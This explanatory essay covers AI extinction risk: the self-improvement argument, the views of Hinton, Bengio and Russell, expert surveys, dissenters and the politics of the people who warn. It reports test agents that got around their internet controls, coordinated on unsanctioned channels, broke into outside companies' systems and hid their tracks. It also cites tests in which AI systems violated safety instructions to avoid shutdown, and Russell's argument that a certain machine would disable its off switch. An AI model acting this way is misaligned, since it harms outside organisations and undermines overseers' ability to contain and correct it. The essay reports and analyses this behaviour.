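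Researchers now call Good's intelligence explosion recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first new model takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Three models would arrive in 21 months instead of 36, and if the pattern continued, all later models would arrive within the following three months. Shortages of chips and electricity would break the pattern, but oversight could break down well before that. If thorough safety tests take four months, the third model arrives before the tests on the second are finished.

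Progress can also slow down. If each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that AI's help doesn't make up for it, every model takes longer to build than the one before, and there is no intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement over timing is about whether this slowdown or an explosion is closer to the truth.

The conclusion follows only if four parts of this argument hold: AI systems pursue goals, those goals differ from what people intended, the systems seek to keep running or gain resources in ways that undermine control, and oversight fails. A person who gives each part a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, will put the chance of all four at about 66%. At 70% each, the chance is 24%, and at 50% it is 6%. People who disagree moderately about each part can therefore disagree widely about the result. Acceleration is not required, because people could also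 lose control of a system that improved slowly, but it makes that outcome more likely by leaving less time to notice and repair a failure.

For loss of control to cause extinction, a system that nobody can switch off would also have to kill people, either because they were in its way or as a side effect of taking resources they need to live. This is the most speculative part of the case.

### Where Hinton, Bengio and Russell differ

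Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had come to think that digital minds might have an advantage over biological ones. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each learn from different material and then combine what they learned by sharing their internal numbers, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences. Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he changed his mind. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%.

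Hinton doubts that people can keep a much more intelligent system submissive. He knows of hardly any case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, except a baby controlling its mother. In August 2025 he therefore proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would care about people even when it had the power to ignore them. He admitted that he didn't know how. In January 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it made him very sad that people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough.

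Bengio would rather avoid giving the most capable systems goals at all. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It could also guard other systems by estimating the chance that an ordinary agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if the chance was too high. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, and in January 2026 he said this work had made him a good deal more optimistic.

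Bengio's plan faces commercial difficulties as much as technical ones. Companies sell agents because customers want work done, and a rival could turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. The plan may need rules to prevent this.

Russell keeps the goals but makes the machine unsure of them. He has a mathematical argument for this, which he published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which. The machine can go ahead, switch itself off, or tell the owner and let the owner decide:

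value of going ahead = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

value of switching itself off = 0

value of letting the owner decide = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

In Russell's calculation, a machine that is unsure whether its plan is good does best by leaving the off switch in its owner's hands, because the owner will stop the plan exactly when it is bad. If the machine were certain that the plan was good, leaving the switch with the owner would gain it nothing, and if the owner sometimes pressed the switch by mistake, the machine would do better by disabling it. Russell concludes that the root of the problem is the usual practice of giving machines a fixed objective. But his calculation assumes a machine that already aims at what is good for its owner, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that in a large neural network.

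Only Hinton relies on a numerical estimate of the risk. Bengio has argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Russell thinks developers should have to show that the risk is tiny, as the builders of a nuclear power station must. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that governments were allowing companies to play Russian roulette with every human being on earth. He has also been the most doubtful of the three that bigger language models would be enough to reach superintelligence, while Bengio has urged governments to prepare for serious danger within a few years.

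Bengio, Hinton and Russell have also taken different positions on policy. In March 2023 Bengio and Russell signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months, but Hinton did not. By October 2025 all three were calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone went ahead.

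### The agents that left their test

These arguments were mostly about future systems until the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which Altman called a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later reported that, during internal tests of their hacking ability, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels, and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems.

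METR, an independent research institute, found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had at first thought that one or two agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

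Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* (Quoth the Raven, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI made their announcements about a week apart, and both paused some of their tests, PBS reported.

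The July incident matches several parts of the researchers' argument. The agents were pursuing a goal that had diverged from what the testers wanted, they acquired access and resources that helped them pursue it, and the controls failed. The incident fits less well with the idea that AI systems will try to preserve themselves, since Amodei later wrote that the agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. But this is still consistent with the theory, which predicts only that an agent will stay running when doing so serves its goal. When a thousand others are working on the same task, losing one agent may not matter to that goal.

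OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the test was about hacking, so the agents were doing the sort of thing they had been asked to do, but to the wrong target. Agents with normal safeguards and a routine office task might behave much better. No one permanently lost control of the agents, either. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that goals can go wrong and containment can fail than that a catastrophe is approaching.

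### The warnings of September 2026

In his resignation posts of 8 September, Jacob Coxon gave a warning much like those more senior people had given at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. But Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He accused both of racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives".

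He wrote that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not call the safety work at either company fake.

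In the most quoted passage, which appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Quoth the Raven quotes him as saying that in some aggressive scenarios "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

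Coxon thought the recent security incidents had made it more realistic for American laboratories to agree to slow down. According to Lebanon24's *باحثٌ بارز استقال*, an Arabic report on the posts, stopping a worldwide race would be harder and might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on advancing the most capable models until rules and safeguards were in place. Coxon also urged researchers who stayed in the laboratories to demand different conditions.

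Outsiders can't easily check Coxon's claim about private fears, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned his expertise. Replies from two specialists who still worked at Anthropic therefore carry more weight than the original post. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that the most senior employees were generally the most worried.

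Both men were contradicting the impression that their employer had the problem under control, which makes their statements more credible than a press release. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and two colleagues from one company are not independent witnesses. Nolan reported a broader sign of concern inside the industry in July, when more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

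*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on Saturday 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that would be very hard to remove.

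He was not asking companies to stop training models. His plan has three parts:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support, because they are legally difficult.
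- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers finally had something relevant to study. With this reasoning he also answers a common objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time.

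Amodei describes the odds differently from Hubinger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published that November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. A single percentage hides this, since the same person might give a high figure for a reckless race and a low one for a careful programme.

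Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would adopt the outside evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He also postponed OpenAI's public offering until 2027, citing safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. Musk responded, "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes does not amount to endorsing the whole plan.

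Musk soon qualified even that. He said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. This would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would not have helped in July, when most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had never released. Musk and Amodei agreed that there was a problem but favored different remedies, and Musk's would do little to reduce the danger of an accident inside a laboratory.

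### How close were the paraphrases?

Two days after Amodei's essay, in a post quoted by Hindustan Times, Trump described the fear as AI conquering and destroying the world, with robots "marching into our Cities" to wipe everyone out. The part about conquest and destruction roughly summarises the researchers' warnings, since Turing wrote of machines taking control and Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone. The marching robots do not come from these warnings. Amodei lists the dangers as loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and Coxon warned of systems that could break into computers and gain real influence and resources.

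The word "robots" matters, even if it was only a colourful term for AI, because it suggests the wrong test. Someone who expects robots in the street will be reassured by not seeing any, but the agents in July attacked another company for six days using only software.

Johnson's version, that "everybody says" we will all be "dead in 10 years", is closer to the texts than it may seem. Ten years matches Hubinger's estimate and is longer than Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, which was little more than three or four years away, depending on whether one counts 2030. The important difference is that Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill us all, not that it would. He was reporting what people in the industry believed.

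One well-known warning, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, comes close to the certainty that Johnson objected to. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. But their warning is conditional, and they do not say when this will happen. Their book is at the extreme end of the warnings, and treating it as typical would be as misleading as treating Musk's three words that way.

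People who sympathised with the warnings also distorted them. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* summarised Coxon's thread as saying that AI company leaders were doing nothing about the danger, but Coxon had criticised them for doing too little while racing ahead.

Amodei, one of the main people warning about AI risk, had himself objected to exaggeration eight months before Trump's posts, and partly agreed with the critics about the style of some warnings. Amodei (2026) warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent during 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action that the evidence did not justify. He thought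 a backlash was inevitable.

The 2023 and 2025 statements do not name a party or a candidate. Amodei doesn't name one either when he sets out his reasons and his plan, which he addresses to companies and governments. In his widely reported posts, Coxon blames OpenAI and Anthropic and appeals to people who work in AI laboratories. In a post that RedState reproduces, the commentator Parker Thayer nevertheless called Coxon's thread the start of a well-funded operation to win support for Democrats. Thayer began his case with Coxon's small following and Coxon's approach to the Wall Street Journal, which are facts about how the message spread.

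These texts are political even though they don't name parties. A prohibition on superintelligence would require laws, and a temporary ban on more capable models might too. Amodei wants governments to make his competitors accept the evaluators that Anthropic has accepted. These are demands on whoever holds power, and in September 2026 Republicans held the White House.

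## How widely do AI experts share the concern?

The signatures on the 2023 statement on extinction can't show how common the worry is among AI researchers, because the signers volunteered and nobody recorded how many researchers read it and didn't sign. A few hundred signatures are compatible with almost any level of agreement in a field of many thousands. Finding out how common the worry is requires asking the same question of researchers who never volunteered an opinion.

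### The longest-running survey

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Grace's team asked about half of them how likely they thought AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares, who later put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard, report that the researchers' median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

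The team repeated the survey in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the team emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It excluded people it had invited by mistake and analysed the other 1,580. The median estimate had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

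AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, during the quarrel over Coxon's resignation and Trump's posts. But researchers had answered the survey 21 months earlier, so the midterm campaign can't have influenced their answers. The concern also appeared in the 2016 round, when the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

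The later question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them, so a researcher who answers 10% may put the chance of extinction well below that.

### How to read the percentages

If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the 2023 survey. The median describes the typical researcher, while the one who answered 60% accounts for most of the mean. But a listener who can't tell which of the five is the best judge, and so trusts them equally, should still estimate 16.2%.

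People also tend to answer in round numbers. Because hardly anyone writes 7%, the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a modest number of people change their answers. The mean rose by only about two percentage points between 2023 and 2024, and I would trust it more than the median to show how far opinion moved.

Experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Grace's team asked a separate group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%, both higher than for the general question. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large, and the most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism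 makes the outcome easier to imagine. DailyAI reported that the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are even more sensitive to how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date was 2098. Because answers vary this much with wording, the surveys can show whether the field thinks the risk is negligible, but not whether it puts the risk at 5% or 10%.

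In a comment under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk and may never have opened a survey on the subject. The 2023 response rate was 15%, so their absence could have skewed the results considerably. Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, arguing that misunderstandings about the method had led people to underrate its credibility.

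Kestin and Soares's audience shows how strong self-selection can be. Before the Harvard event began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, roughly three times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction, though Kestin and Soares point out that the wording and date also differed. Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace's team thinks its sample has too few people from the frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which the sample was drawn.

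The bias would have to be very large to make the concern a fringe view. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share in 2024 would be about 34% instead of 51%. If they were four times as likely to reply, it would be about 21%.

### Worth worrying about, or likely?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of its 111 participants agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Of the available figures, this one looks most like a consensus. Field recruited the participants by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

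In the same survey, though, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as an engineer can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of collapsing bridges and still want other engineers to worry about it. But the 78% therefore doesn't measure how many experts expect a catastrophe, or even how many think one is reasonably likely.

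Many AI researchers are seriously concerned about losing control of AI, but few call it their main worry. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended question. In Grace's 2024 survey, 46% had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83% for AI spreading false information such as deepfakes and 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

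The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which seems to describe the same survey, adds that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine points on the 30.4%, and September's alarming headlines may have affected the answers.

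"Catastrophic" can mean different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the others answered and then revise their own. Its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if things continue as they are. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, as well as a million deaths, so its figures can't be compared directly with those in Grace's surveys, though they sound much worse. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. The experts were therefore mostly estimating the chance of large disasters of a familiar size, not of human extinction.

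Professional forecasters have been less worried than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, to debate one another for months. The debate hardly narrowed the gap between them, and by the end the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

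Superforecasters have predicted AI progress badly, which weakens the usual reason for preferring their number, their track record. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Both groups greatly underestimated what AI would be able to do, though this doesn't mean they also underestimated the harm it might do. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers other dangers as well. In it, experts gave about a 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

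### Two official assessments

Governments have also asked scientists to set out what they can agree on. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the content.

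The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out five months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use more often. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some find it implausible, some find it likely, and others think it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

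A second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was set up by the UN General Assembly in 2025 and has 40 members from 37 countries. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel concluded that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people grant them more agency, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Individual members did not have to endorse every point.

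The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject on 21 September with a brief on the Hugging Face attack. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal, capability and opportunity) had now come together in a real system. The brief also found, more worryingly, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did.

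The Associated Press, in a story carried by Boston 25 News, said a new UN science report warned of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. "Slight" seems to be the agency's own word, not the scientists' estimate. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in its summary of the September brief that the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel also declined to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

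Bengio led one of these projects and jointly led the other, so anyone who distrusts him has reason to give the two less weight than two independent sources. Committees also tend to settle on wording that no member will object to, which leaves out the strongest warnings and doubts. The UN panel's members include scientists from China, Russia, Chile and Pakistan, and most of them have no obvious interest in a Democratic victory in the midterms.

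### The dissenters

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. Field notes that he puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because a system trained mainly on text has no real understanding of the physical world, little lasting memory and a poor ability to plan. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently worried about controlling machines smarter than people.

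LeCun also thinks the fear confuses intelligence with the wish to dominate. People compete for status because they descend from social animals that did so, and machines have no such ancestry. He expects engineers to give AI systems objectives and guardrails and improve them as they go. His favourite comparison is the jet engine, which nobody could have made safe before building it.

The usual reply to the point about domination is instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI could seek power as a means to some other goal, without any wish to dominate. The attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026 bears on the point about language models, because the agents that carried it out were built on them. Those agents understood computer networks well enough to break in, even if they lacked an understanding of the physical world. LeCun could fairly answer that breaking into a company is far from defeating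 humanity, which may well require the abilities he says are missing.

The jet engine argument is the better one, and I find it hard to dismiss. Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, and no crash was large enough to prevent them from doing so. The same method works for AI if the early failures are small. LeCun expects them to be, because he thinks no laboratory will go from a harmless system to an all-powerful one overnight. Those who warn of catastrophe fear that a capable system would hide its bad behaviour until a failure was too large to repair. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both views, since people survived it and learned a good deal from it, but it also involved agents covering their tracks.

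Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning group and the teaching company Coursera, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he sought out researchers who were worried, asked them how exactly AI would wipe out humanity, and found their answers too vague to assess. He also gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a pretend function for starting a nuclear war and told it to reduce carbon emissions, pointing out that people were the main cause. The model instead suggested measures such as an advertising campaign.

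Ng compares AI to the electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or guide a bomb. He argues that governments should regulate dialysis machines and bombs rather than motors, because rules on the technology would crush the small developers who share their models freely. In 2023 he also accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get such rules. Sacks made much the same accusation against Anthropic two years later.

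One polite refusal from a 2023 model was not strong evidence about later, far more capable models. The comparison with a motor fails on the point in dispute, because a motor does not try to get around its fuse box. But researchers have only partly answered the complaint about vagueness. They can now describe in some detail how agents might escape a test and spread through the internet, but their accounts of how everyone would then die remain speculative.

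Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dissent in a different way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they reject the assumption that this ends in superintelligence, and they think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capability. For example, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system might still need ten years to work out who is liable for its mistakes.

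They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming by having a computer mark millions of attempts, but they can't do this for open-ended work such as foreign policy. The three authors want institutional reform, and they think the most neglected defence against AI's dangers is societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

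Kapoor and his colleagues' argument that organisations adopt AI slowly is strong for jobs and economic growth. It is less reassuring about an accident inside a laboratory, because the agents in the July incident didn't need a hospital or ministry to adopt them first. If AI speeds up AI research, that too can happen within a handful of companies that are eager to change. Developers can also train AI to hack, because a break-in either works or doesn't. Holding on to power despite suspicious people, armies and power cuts looks far more open-ended, which would make it harder to train. That is a good reason to side with Kapoor and his colleagues for anyone who thinks loss of control requires holding on to power, but not for anyone who thinks a botnet that nobody can remove would be enough.

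### Politics or technical judgement?

None of these arguments depends on a view about tax or immigration. LeCun has sharply criticized Trump in public for years, yet he takes the extinction warnings less seriously than many Republican senators do. Ng made his accusation of fearmongering while a Democrat was president.

In Field's survey, respondents' opinions formed two clusters, which differ over how AI systems will behave. People in the first cluster see AI as a tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. The second cluster sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Field collected no personal information, so the survey can't show how the respondents vote.

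Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

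I think this explanation is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through the same Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. They knew the vocabulary and firmly disagreed that the risks are overstated, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation. The worry may also come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

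Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. Respondents read a randomly chosen passage, which might be Russell explaining the problem of alignment or an ordinary magazine article that never mentioned extinction, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, and Field found no statistically clear effect. A few minutes' reading teaches people only a little, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect a somewhat larger effect. Sceptics can also point out that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did. 51% of the sample agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, so many people evidently accept the idea without knowing its name.

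The researchers are much more evenly divided over the pace of AI development. In Grace's 2024 survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Since half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, quite a few must either think that speed has little to do with the danger or believe that the benefits are worth the risk. Values, and perhaps politics, have the most room to influence views on what to do.

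### Experts and voters

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 kinds of harm, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and they rated existential outcomes in particular as more likely. They also wanted slower development. If researchers had talked the public into a panic, one might expect the researchers to be at least as frightened as the voters.

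Voters and experts both thought existential outcomes much less likely than economic trouble or loss of privacy, but much worse if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or charities to manage the risks, an approach close to what Trump told the United Nations he would never accept. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts wanted technology companies to manage them.

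The expert sample is small. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 researchers and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 1.5% agreed to take part. The paper leaves open whether voters or experts are closer to the truth. Voters may overreact to vivid subjects such as terrorism, while experts have a professional interest in playing down dangers that their own work may create.

Voters' fear does not seem to come from expecting AI to be more powerful than experts do. Portfolio cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from specialists and the public. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. For example, the experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. Yet in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts and only 17% of American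 adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public perhaps expects worse results from weaker AI because it has less faith in the people who will be using it.

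## What are the politics of the people who warn?

Among people who work on AI safety and have described their politics in a survey, most lean left and hardly any call themselves conservative. This is the best evidence for the membership claim, that the people who warn belong to one side.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports two surveys run in 2024 by AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself. In one, of about 125 alignment researchers, roughly 55% called themselves progressive to some extent and four called themselves conservative. In the other, of about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work, roughly 80% were progressive and two were conservative. In a larger survey of effective altruists that year, 70% of respondents leaned left and 4.5% leaned right.

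AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on two web forums, so it missed people who don't read them. That can't explain the whole imbalance, because even if conservatives had been five times less likely than everyone else to answer, they would make up only about 14% of alignment researchers. AE Studio warned that the shortage of conservatives could cause the same problems as it does in universities, especially as both groups did more policy advocacy.

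Some of the field's best-known people and funders fit the pattern. Amodei backed Kamala Harris against Trump in 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures, pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the US AI Safety Institute, worked on AI in the Biden administration and later took jobs at Anthropic. Even Trump's comparison with the climate movement has some basis, because Bill McKibben, who co-founded the climate campaign 350.org, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

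But McKibben was one of hundreds of signers, and the two most eminent, Hinton and Bengio, live in Canada. Anthropic has also recruited from the right, adding Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in 2026.

### Where the money went

Donations are firmer evidence than survey answers, because they cost the donor money and the government publishes them. Transformer, a publication about AI, tracks what AI companies and their staff give to candidates and groups involved in the fight over AI policy. Its main donor, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety work. Transformer lists seven candidates who received donations from Anthropic's staff. All are Democrats, and together they received about $780,000. Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon's warning, gave four of them $7,000 each, the legal limit.

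None of the $780,000 went to Republicans, and donors with no preference between the parties would probably have found at least one to support. But about 60% of the money went to Alex Bores in Manhattan and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, who had both written state laws on AI safety and were running mainly against other Democrats for seats their party was almost certain to keep. Those donations are better evidence of what the donors wanted done about AI than of which party they wanted to run Congress. The $192,000 for Manny Rutinel, who was running for a Colorado seat held by a Republican, is better evidence of partisanship.

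These donors were also few. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* calculated that Anthropic employees who gave directly to campaigns had given an average of more than $12,500 each by the end of March 2026. Their donations totaled just over $880,000, which implies about 70 donors at a company that employs thousands.

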